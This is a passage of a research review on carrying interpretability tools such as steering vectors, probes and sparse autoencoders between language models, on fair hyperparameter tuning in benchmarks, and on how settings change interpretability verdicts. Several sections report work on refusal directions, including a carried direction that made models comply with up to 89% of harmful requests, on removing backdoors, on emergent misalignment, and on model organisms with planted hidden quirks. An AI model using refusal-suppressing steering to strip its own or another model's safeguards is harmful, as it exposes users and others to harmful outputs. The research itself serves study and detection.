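Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score, which measures how well the map's prompts represent the tool's direction. Suppose that the two models' activations really are linearly related, so that y = xA + b plus random noise. The new model's own direction is then δA on average. Ridge regression doesn't recover A exactly. If X holds the original model's activations on the map's prompts, one prompt per row and with the mean subtracted, the regression on average gives

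W = SA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

The carried direction is therefore δSA instead of δA. The matrix S acts as a filter. Along each principal axis of the prompt activations, it multiplies δ by s/(s + λ), where s is the total squared variation along that axis. The factor is close to 1 if the activations vary a lot along the axis and 0 if they don't vary at all. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that survives the filter:

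c = |δS| / |δ|.

For example, the direction δ = (3, 4) has length 5. If the activations vary only along the first axis and the penalty is negligible, the filter keeps the 3 and deletes the 4. This leaves (3, 0), which has length 3, so coverage is 3/5.

How much harm this does depends on the new model. If it uses the same coordinates as the original one, its own direction is also (3, 4), and the carried direction is off by about 53 degrees. If the new model ignores the second axis, its own direction is (3, 0) and the carried one is perfect, with the same coverage of 3/5. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle θ between the two directions satisfies

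sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and grows when the new model represents the tool's direction weakly compared with others. In the first case κ is 1 and the bound is 4/5, which is exactly the sine of the angle. In the second case the bound exceeds 1, so it says nothing.

Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and performance was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, maps with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. These runs reuse the same 11 models, so they provide much less evidence than 16,000 independent runs would. With the general map, coverage didn't predict which pairs of models would do well on refusal (correlation −0.05), as one would expect if the pairs differ in κ.

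The ARC result shows how similar the prompts need to be. The general map's prompts already included 600 ARC questions, yet the map recovered only 16%. Those prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

If no suitable prompts are available, choosing the source model carefully can help. For each candidate source, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the new model's activations with mapped ones on ordinary questions and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed the predictions least raised refusal recovery with the general map from 54% to 67%. The best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

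Armstrong and colleagues also cite the success with task prompts as evidence of a shared refusal mechanism, but this is less convincing. If harmful and harmless instructions are linearly separable in the original model, a regression fitted on both will predict the new model's average activation for each. The difference between the two predictions will then be close to the new model's own refusal direction, even if the new model distinguishes the instructions in an unrelated way. The lower figure of 54% is better evidence of a shared representation, because the general map was fitted without these instructions.

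### Earlier failures and mixed results

Three of the same researchers had earlier found that maps between models failed when tested on a different task. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps between 20 pairs of models, using either TruthfulQA questions or arithmetic problems. They scored the maps by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA averaged −3.83 on arithmetic, and maps fitted on arithmetic averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The researchers concluded that models keep the two kinds of reasoning in separate subspaces.

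The later study points to the choice of prompts instead. A single linear map fitted on all nine datasets averaged an R² of 0.47, almost the same as the 0.48 for maps fitted and tested on one dataset each, so one map can work for all nine. But maps fitted on eight of the datasets averaged −0.62 on the ninth, so they still predict poorly on datasets they weren't fitted on.

A map with a negative R² can still carry directions well. If all its predictions are off by the same amount, R² falls, but the error cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from another. In the earlier study, the researchers also tried to correct one model's answers by overwriting its activations with translated ones from another model. R² was practically unrelated to how often this worked (a correlation of −0.07).

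The failure Syed (2026) reports in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* is harder to explain by coverage alone. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into replies to unrelated prompts. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behaviour reduced the number of affected replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction from another model reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 ordered pairs of models. But in all six, at least one control, such as a random direction of the same length, had half the effect or more.

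The length of the carried directions may be part of the reason. Random directions had almost no effect on Qwen when Syed matched their length to Qwen's own direction, but a random direction matched to one carried from Gemma had at least half the carried direction's effect. Syed suggests that the models are sensitive to any disturbance near the relevant direction, but this alone doesn't explain why random directions mattered in only one test. If the carried direction was much longer than Qwen's own, any push of that size might have disrupted the model. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction to a given model at the same strength.

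The two studies also measured different things. Almost any disruption might stop a model from adding unwanted code, but a random push rarely makes it refuse a harmless request. Low coverage may have contributed too, since Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts with a fixed penalty, but nobody has calculated the score for those maps.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal steered five models with directions carried across all 20 ordered pairs. The carried directions had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the models' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The difference between carried directions and the models' own was not significant (p = 0.14). Since even the models' own directions beat the baseline by only about two points, this measure can't show much about how well directions transfer. Agarwal also found that carried steering worked less well in models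 below about 1.7 billion parameters. In the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, the two models below that size recovered 97% and 102% with task prompts, so the limit may have been in the maps used to carry the directions.

Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transferred better than steering vectors. They fitted maps between three models on neutral text, mostly from Wikipedia. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' advantage over chance, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a very accurate probe can lose much of its separation between classes with little drop in its score. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than the steering vectors in nine comparisons. The maps also predicted activations much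 less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral ones, as the coverage account would predict.

### Earlier successes, including whole sparse autoencoders

Other studies had already carried steering vectors between models successfully. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, did so for refusal and for removing backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. They fitted their maps on each task's own data, so good coverage may be one reason they succeeded. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* also reports that simple linear maps can align concept directions and carry steering between models.

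Chen and colleagues transferred whole sparse autoencoders from smaller to larger models in the same family. They fitted one map from the large model's activations to the small model's and another back, and trained the two to undo each other. One can then map an activation from the large model down, apply the small model's autoencoder and map the result back up. Because both maps are linear apart from an offset, one can also multiply them into the autoencoder's weights to get a new autoencoder that runs directly on the large model.

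The carried-over autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than fully trained ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a small model's dictionary can only describe a subspace with as many dimensions as the small model has. They were more useful as a starting point for training. To explain about 90% of the variance in Pythia-160M's activations, an autoencoder that started from one carried over from Pythia-70M needed 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

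Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between GPT-2 models, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors that change the language of a reply, when transferred between two Gemma models, worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

### Carrying tools to other architectures

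All 11 models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* are transformers, so its title is broader than what the experiments tested. Armstrong and colleagues also transferred only directions and a linear probe between models, and they note that autoencoder features and circuits may need other kinds of map.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes FLAN-T5, a transformer with a somewhat different design that has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. For the three pairs of ordinary language models, a learned map picked out the matching activation in the other model from a set of candidates 45% to 50% of the time, well above chance. The paper concludes that transferring activations during text generation is "architecture-dependent rather than universal".

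The evidence for hybrids is better, although Sadeghi and Becker did not design their study to test them. One of their three models, Qwen3.5-9B, is a hybrid, and the other two are transformers. In averages calculated from their published figures, steering vectors carried between Qwen and the transformers kept 60% of the native effect for truthfulness and 77% for sentiment, compared with 53% and 71% for vectors carried between the two transformers. In this small sample, carrying vectors to or from the hybrid was therefore no harder than carrying them between transformers. The experiments that moved a block of layers from a Qwen hybrid into a Granite hybrid also relied on fitted linear maps.

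For purely recurrent models, the closest evidence is that Paulo and colleagues successfully steered Mamba and RWKV, using vectors they computed afresh in each model rather than carried over from another. Carrying a vector from a transformer to Mamba would probably work if the map between them were fitted on prompts that included the task, because the regression could then learn Mamba's own direction almost directly. Fitting the map only on ordinary text would better test whether the two architectures represent the concept in corresponding ways.

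## What does machine learning know about tuning budgets and fair comparison?

When researchers tuned competing methods by similar amounts, much of the progress reported in several subfields shrank or disappeared. But similar tuning is hard to define, because the winner can change with how many settings researchers try for each method, the range they choose from, and how long each trial takes. Function vectors, for example, outperformed task vectors only after a much larger search. Researchers have studied the problem most thoroughly for optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a network's weights during training.

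### Progress that shrank after retuning

Language modelling provided an early warning that unequal tuning can distort comparisons between architectures. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used automatic search to tune the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s. The tuned LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a standard test, where a much newer architecture with more than twice as many parameters had scored 62.4.

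The same thing happened with generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to fool a second network. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven versions in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018). Most reached similar scores after enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the original design.

In metric learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together, papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) retested old and new methods under equal conditions and found that the gains were marginal. Tuning was one cause of the inflated claims, and another was that many of the papers had chosen their settings on the test set.

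*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports a similar result for domain generalization, where a model must work on a kind of data it never saw in training. No specialised algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under the same conditions.

### The expected best score for a given budget

Reporting only the best score hides how hard it was to find. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best score after n tries, for every n up to the number actually run.

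Suppose a researcher picks settings at random, and let F(v) be the share of settings that score v or less. The best of n tries is at most v only if every try is, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ.

Let G(v) be the share of settings that score strictly less than v. The probability that the best score is exactly v is then F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ, and the expected best score is

E[best of n] = Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ],

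where the sum runs over all possible scores. In practice, the researcher estimates F and G from the runs of a single random search, so the curve needs no extra experiments.

In an imaginary comparison, tool A scores 0.60 at every setting, while tool B has five equally likely settings that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. After three tries, the chance that B's best score is 0.9 is 1 − (4/5)³, or 48.8%. The chance that its best is 0.5 is 29.6%, with 15.2% for 0.4, 5.6% for 0.3 and 0.8% for 0.2. Weighting each score by its chance gives B an expected best score of 0.67.

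| Number of tries | Tool A | Tool B, settings may repeat | Tool B, no setting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

In the usual version of the calculation, where settings may repeat, B overtakes A on average at the third try. A comparison with two tries would therefore favour A, and one with five would clearly favour B. But B beats A only if the search finds the 0.9 setting, so after three tries A still wins slightly more than half the time.

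The last column matters when the five scores are a sample from a much larger space of settings. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is biased downward. It treats the observed scores as if they were the whole space and allows the same run to count twice. Averaging over groups of different runs removes the bias. In this example, the winner then changes on the second try instead of the third.

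In real comparisons, the winner can also depend on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional network on a five-grade sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about ten tries, and the convolutional network had the higher expected accuracy after that. Another of their experiments compared three ways of representing words, with the budget measured in time. Fixed word vectors were best with less than two hours of computation, features from a frozen pretrained model were best between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuning that model was best with budgets such as ten days.

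The curve can't predict results for more tries than the researcher ran. It shows validation scores, which can be higher than the chosen setting's score on new data because they were used to choose that setting. It also depends on the space from which the settings were drawn.

### Counting the cost of tuning an optimizer

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, which give each weight its own step size. Researchers disagreed about whether Adam was easier to tune than SGD. A 2017 study found that it was not, but used search grids chosen by hand for each dataset.

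*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) argues that an optimizer should be defined as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings. Without that distribution, Adam's ease of tuning is undefined, because nothing specifies which settings a user should try first. With it, researchers can simulate a random search and measure the expected best score at each tuning budget.

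They did this for nine tasks, including image classification and text prediction. At every budget, tuning only Adam's learning rate and leaving its other settings at their defaults was the choice most likely to win. The SGD variants performed about 20% worse early in the search and about 10% worse later. On the classification tasks, tuning all four of Adam's settings gave worse results on average than tuning one until about 16 tries. With large budgets, it came within 2% to 3% overall. Tuning extra settings can therefore be a disadvantage at small budgets, even when it makes a better result possible.

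To find the distributions, Teja S and colleagues first ran a broad search on the benchmark's tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted the distributions to those. They did not count this search toward the tuning budget because others can reuse the distributions. But they tested the optimizers on largely the same tasks, so the results may overstate how easy the optimizers are to tune on a new task.

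Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, testing 15 optimizers on eight problems. They ran each optimizer once with default settings and also gave it budgets of 25, 50 and 75 tuning runs. They combined these four budgets with four schedules for changing the learning rate during training, for a total of 53,760 runs. For the largest budget, they narrowed the search ranges around the best fifth of earlier runs, so that search was better informed as well as longer.

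No optimizer was clearly best across the eight problems. Fifty tuning runs gave a median improvement of about 3.4% over the default settings, although the effect varied widely. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one. Most of the problems were small and none used a transformer, so the ranking may be out of date.

### AlgoPerf's two tuning rules

AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training algorithms, turns these ideas into rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a set of workloads, each combining a model, a dataset and a target score. For each workload, the benchmark measures how long an algorithm takes to reach the target on fixed hardware.

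Before designing the rules, they measured how much separate tuning for each workload matters. They tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on eight workloads. Whichever single setting they chose for an optimizer, there was always a workload on which it did at least 16.9% worse than the best setting for that workload. So a benchmark needs to state whether users may retune. AlgoPerf has a separate competition for each answer, and Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, described the rules of the first round:

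- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies one range of settings for all workloads. On each workload, the organisers try five settings from that range and count only the fastest successful run. They repeat this with five random seeds and take the median.
- **Self-tuning.** The algorithm gets one run per workload and no outside help. It may adjust its own settings, but the time this takes counts as training time. The time limit was three times as long as under external tuning.

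The external rule represents a user with five machines, who can run five trials at once, while the self-tuning rule represents a user with one machine or a model too expensive to train twice.

Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28% faster than the baseline. Under self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. With its single fixed setting, it would have ranked eighth under external tuning.

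AlgoPerf also guards against overfitting to its workloads. The organisers hold out variants of each workload, with changes such as a different activation function or normalisation layer. An entry that fails on a variant loses its score on the original workload. Under external tuning, five algorithms, including the baseline, reached the target on a workload for predicting molecular properties but lost their scores because they failed on a variant.

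In the next round, the winner depends on how the settings are chosen. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 settings for each of four optimizers on nine workloads. Each score is the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, so higher is better. The table compares the best single setting for all nine workloads with the best setting for each workload.

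| Optimizer | Settings to tune | One setting for all workloads | Best setting for each workload | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon, a recent optimizer that treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of as separate numbers, is clearly the best when each optimizer is tuned separately for each of the nine workloads. NAdamW, a variant of Adam, is slightly ahead when each optimizer has to use one setting for all nine. Both results are valid, but they measure different things. Even the shared-setting scores probably overstate performance on a new workload, because the researchers chose the settings on the same nine workloads. Some scores also rely on projected finishing times for runs that missed the target.

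The second-place entry on the self-tuning leaderboard was a version of AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to Adam. The entrant had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads ran for only about 8,000 to 113,000, so it barely switched on. The entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, a standard version of Adam. A version in which the slower average did switch on finished 12th of 13. If no one had checked whether the average switched on, AdEMAMix would have received credit for good tuning of an older method.

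### What happened to claimed speedups

New optimizers for language models usually have to beat AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that alternatives train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of the comparisons behind these claims ran AdamW with settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW without being any better than a properly tuned version of it.

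They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives one setting at a time, repeating the process until no change helped much. They did this in full for models of up to about 500 million parameters, then used the trends to predict good settings for larger ones. To measure speed, they estimated how much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as each alternative, and divided that by the amount the alternative had used. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast.

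Better tuning explains much of the drop from 2 to 1.4, but the further drop to 1.1 came as models got larger. A comparison on small models alone would not have shown it, even with fair tuning. Soap's designers had tuned the AdamW baseline for their optimizer separately, and their claim of a 1.4-fold speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured, which supports the tuning explanation.

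Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each update. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a comparison can be biased against AdamW if it keeps its default settings while a new method is tuned extensively, or against the new method if that method reuses AdamW's settings. The survey lists nine things to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, including batch size and the length of the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises.

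Careful tuning does not guarantee agreement. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models over about 30,000 GPU hours. They ranked AdEMAMix and MARS first for models with 720 million parameters, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon, Soap and other matrix-based methods beat MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, because they used at least 400,000 tokens per step and Semenov's group used far fewer in its most thorough tuning. Wen and colleagues also tried higher learning rates and tuned Muon's separately for different parts of the model. This is only one side's account, but it shows that two groups can each tune carefully and still search different ranges of settings.

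Some gains survive equal tuning. *Muon-C* (2026) adapts Muon to convolutional layers and tests each optimizer at ten learning rates. On small ImageNet images, Muon-C reached an FID of 12.02, compared with 13.24 for ordinary Muon and 13.53 for AdamW. (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.) However, ordinary Muon did best at the highest learning rate tested, so it might have improved with a wider range. On CIFAR-10, both versions of Muon did best at learning rates inside the range, and the gap between them was only 0.12.

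### Why equal numbers of tries may still be unfair

*Muon-C* illustrates that limiting the range of settings can hurt one method more than another. Dahl and colleagues isolated this effect by comparing AdamW with itself. They defined a narrow range of settings and a much broader one that contained it. They then ran 100 settings from each and simulated searches with 20 tries. The narrow range gave better results on all eight workloads. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the typical error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one. If the two versions had been given different names, a reader would have concluded that one was a better optimizer.

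The broad range could never lose with unlimited tries, because it includes everything in the narrow one, but with only 20 it can lose because many tries go to poor settings. However, someone had to find the good region first, and the 20 tries don't include that work. Dahl and colleagues note that a method can seem to need little tuning because its designers discarded many alternatives on the same few workloads. They don't object to this hidden tuning if the method also works on new workloads, so they recommend testing on variants the designers haven't seen.

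Methods with more settings also take more runs to tune. Trying three values of one setting takes three runs, but trying every combination of three values for five settings takes 243. Twenty random tries that would cover one setting well therefore cover five only thinly. This may partly explain why AdEMAMix, which has seven settings, did so poorly in the AlgoPerf comparison.

Tries can also take different amounts of computing time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings each for Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image tasks. Their basic version of Muon processed 34% to 47% as much data per second as AdamW, so the same number of tries gave Muon two to three times as much computing time.

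The final comparison also depended on whether the optimizers were given equal data or equal time. On the language models, Muon's average loss over training was 3% to 4% lower than AdamW's with equal data, but AdamW's was 3% to 7% lower with equal time. On images, Muon did better by both measures. Akhtar and colleagues warn that faster code or larger models could change the equal-time result.

They also simulated smaller tuning budgets by drawing from the 23 settings at random. With one draw, Muon was on average 13.7% worse than its own best setting, and AdamW was 7.5% worse. With ten draws, both were within 1%. Muon seems to lose more when tuning is limited, although this depends on which 23 settings the researchers chose for each optimizer.

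The computing time each try takes doesn't always matter. When Teja S and colleagues repeated their analysis with the budget measured in computing time instead of number of tries, they found almost the same pattern.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, treat the choice of which settings to search as a problem of logic. If searching one region of settings supports the conclusion that method J beats method K, and searching another supports the opposite, a researcher who searched only one region has established neither. Researchers can mislead in this way without intending to.

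*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which an LSTM was trained on Wikipedia text with two forms of momentum, a technique that carries part of each training step over into the next. With learning rates of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, Nesterov momentum beat heavy-ball momentum. With only 10, 20, 30 and 40, heavy-ball won. Each comparison looked fair because both methods had the same grid and ten repeats, but the smaller grid left out the learning rates at which Nesterov did best.

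Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a researcher should draw a conclusion only if nobody with a given amount of computing time could reach the opposite one by choosing a different search. They prove that a modified random search can meet this standard, though a search that exceeds the given computing time could still overturn the result.

### Improvements that did not carry over to other code

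The closest parallel to an interpretability tool that works only on the models it was developed on comes from research on modifying the transformer. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented many published modifications in one shared codebase. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly either minor changes or modifications originally developed in that codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that the original gains depended on implementation details.

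The study may have been too hard on some modifications, because it generally used the same hyperparameters for all of them. A modification that needed a different learning rate would have looked useless. The shared settings also suited the codebase they were developed in, which could have given modifications from that codebase an advantage even if nobody had overfitted anything. The study shows that the published gains were fragile, but it can't fully distinguish modifications that were bad ideas from those that needed different hyperparameters.

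Dahl and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment. They trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, with two optimizers, then changed how far the filters move between positions in the last part of the network. The table gives the test error in percent.

| Optimizer | Standard network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| AdamW | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Nesterov with warm-up | 3.8 | 3.8 |

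The change had made the start of training unstable at high learning rates, and a short warm-up fixed this. Without the last row, the obvious conclusion would be that Nesterov suits one architecture and AdamW the other. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for each network, but their search did not include warm-up, so more tries of the same kind would probably not have helped.

Different implementations of one method can also have different settings. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, one version of Muon scored 0.28 and another, written in a different programming framework, scored 0.42. When Kasimbeg and colleagues ran the higher-scoring version with the other's settings, its score fell to 0.31, so most of the gap came from tuning.

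## How much do settings and test models change the verdict on an interpretability tool?

Changing either the settings or the test models can reverse the verdict on an interpretability tool. The choice of layer can determine whether a tool works on a model at all. In one group of test models with the same architecture and the same hidden behaviour, differences in training alone changed a tool's score twentyfold. Most studies that compare tools across models tuned few settings, and some chose them using the same data they used for the final score, so several of their results could change with different tuning.

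### What users have to choose

| Tool | Main choices left to the user |
|---|---|
| Attribution maps | layer, baseline image, size of blanked patches, amount of added noise, whether to keep negative values |
| Feature visualization | image size, random transformations, strength of the penalty, number of steps |
| Activation patching | which two prompts to pair, how many layers to copy at once, how to measure the effect |
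| Circuit analysis | what to put in place of the parts outside the circuit, how to score the result |
| Lenses | text used to fit the lens, tokens to skip |
| Steering and function vectors | prompts, layer, strength, number of heads |
| Sparse autoencoders | layer, dictionary size, number of active entries, length of training |
| Carrying a tool | prompts used to fit the map, type of map, which layers to pair |

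*SAM* (2020) found that changing a single setting could radically alter the attribution heatmaps of many methods, both those based on gradients and those that cover parts of the image. Their accuracy scores changed too. The paper proposes measuring this sensitivity as part of any evaluation. In the later deletion benchmark on ResNet-50, discarding the signs of the heatmap halved the best method's score.

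Activation patching can be even more sensitive to settings. In the Qwen hybrids, the choice between copying one layer and a whole block determined whether researchers found the lookup mechanism.

### Layers

The clearest evidence on layers comes from Armstrong and colleagues, who added each model's own refusal direction at three depths and five strengths. The table shows the highest percentage of harmless requests that each Llama and Qwen model refused at any strength.

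| Model | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 50 | 31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38 | 88 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Steering three quarters of the way through the model, the direction works perfectly in every Qwen model but produces less than 50% refusal in every Llama model. At a quarter of the depth, Llama-3.1-8B refuses everything and the Qwen models refuse almost nothing. The direction produced at least 50% refusal in four of the study's 11 models at a quarter, nine at halfway and seven at three quarters. Halfway is therefore a sensible default, but no single depth works for every model.

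Layers also matter when a researcher removes a direction. Armstrong and colleagues first removed a single carried direction from every layer. With the map fitted on task prompts alone, this had 79% of the effect of removing the model's own direction. When they instead fitted a separate map and direction for each layer, the carried directions had 101% of the effect of the model's own layer-by-layer directions. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from using a direction estimated at one layer in all the others.

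Moving a tool between models also requires choosing which layers to pair. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) took a direction for suppressing refusal from Llama-3.2-1B, used it to steer other models, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. In Llama-3.2-3B, compliance was 2.3% when layers were paired at the same relative depth and 89.1% with the paper's learned pairing. The order reversed in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 51.8% for relative depth and 20.4% for the learned pairing.

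Layers are commonly paired by relative depth. *VERS* (2026) pairs layers about 70% of the way up, and Armstrong and colleagues used relative depth to carry a refusal direction successfully from the same small Llama model. The method can work well, so the 2.3% probably also depends on other choices, such as the type of map.

The type of map can matter too. Sadeghi and Becker compared their usual linear map with one that can only rotate or reflect the activations. The restricted map transferred probes about as well in 10 of 12 cases. But for the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, it kept only 57% and 76% of the advantage over chance, compared with 86% and 91% for the usual map.

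### Prompts and sparsity

Some choices matter less. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts contained the answer, while others used an instruction or five examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Cosine similarities between vectors built from the same questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pointed in very different directions. But all seven kinds of prompt had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they do different things.

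The behaviour mattered more than the prompt format. Steering pushed about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked best when, for most questions, activations differed in the same direction between an answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. Studies that test the same two models on only a few behaviours may therefore reach different verdicts, depending on which behaviours they choose.

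The number of examples also matters. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same kind of prompt varied widely, while with 200 to 500 they were almost identical. These results come from one model, steered at one layer and mostly at one strength, so the prompt format could matter more with other models, layers or strengths.

For sparse autoencoders, the main setting is how many dictionary entries may be active at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this setting using artificial activations built from known curved shapes. Real models seem to use such shapes for some concepts, such as a circle for the days of the week. Small groups of entries reconstructed the shapes best when about four entries could be active. Unrelated groups each covered part of a shape when fewer could be active, while allowing more led many redundant, less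 specific entries to respond to the same point.

In their theory, the right sparsity depends on how many dimensions a concept's shape occupies, so a sparsity that suits one model's concepts could be wrong for another's, and one value may not suit every concept within a single model. The theory also offers an explanation for why retrained autoencoders learn different features, since different sets of entries can cover the same curve equally well.

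### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour, so they know what a tool ought to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the verdict on a tool depends on how researchers plant the behaviour.

The researchers used three harmless quirks: believing eight false claims about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk into two models with about a billion parameters, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, in seven ways. One way was to alter or add less than 2.5% of the data in the stage of OLMo's original training that teaches the model to prefer some answers over others. The other six added the quirk after that training had finished, using preferred and rejected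 answers, example chats, or documents about the behaviour, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated text.

A stronger quirk is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until all versions showed a quirk about equally often. The five OLMo versions they compared showed the submarine quirk on about 75% to 80% of relevant prompts. They excluded the two versions trained on documents because their ordinary outputs made the quirk too obvious.

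They then tried four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second tool steers the model with the average difference between its activations and those of the original model, to make the quirk show up in unrelated text. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate the same kind of difference into words. Each lens's score is the total probability it gives to quirk-related words among its top 100 words. The table shows the logit lens's results for the submarine quirk in OLMo.

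| How the model learned the quirk | Prompts showing the quirk | Lens score, second-to-last layer | Lens score, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the original preference training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Preference pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Preference pairs afterwards | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example chats afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
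| Example chats afterwards | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

In the last layer, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although all five models have the same architecture and mention submarines about equally often. The choice of layer matters just as much, since the version trained only on example chats has the lowest score in the second-to-last layer and the highest in the last. Comparing activations with the original model's is also essential. When the researchers applied the lens to the trained models alone, every score in the last layer was below 0.00002.

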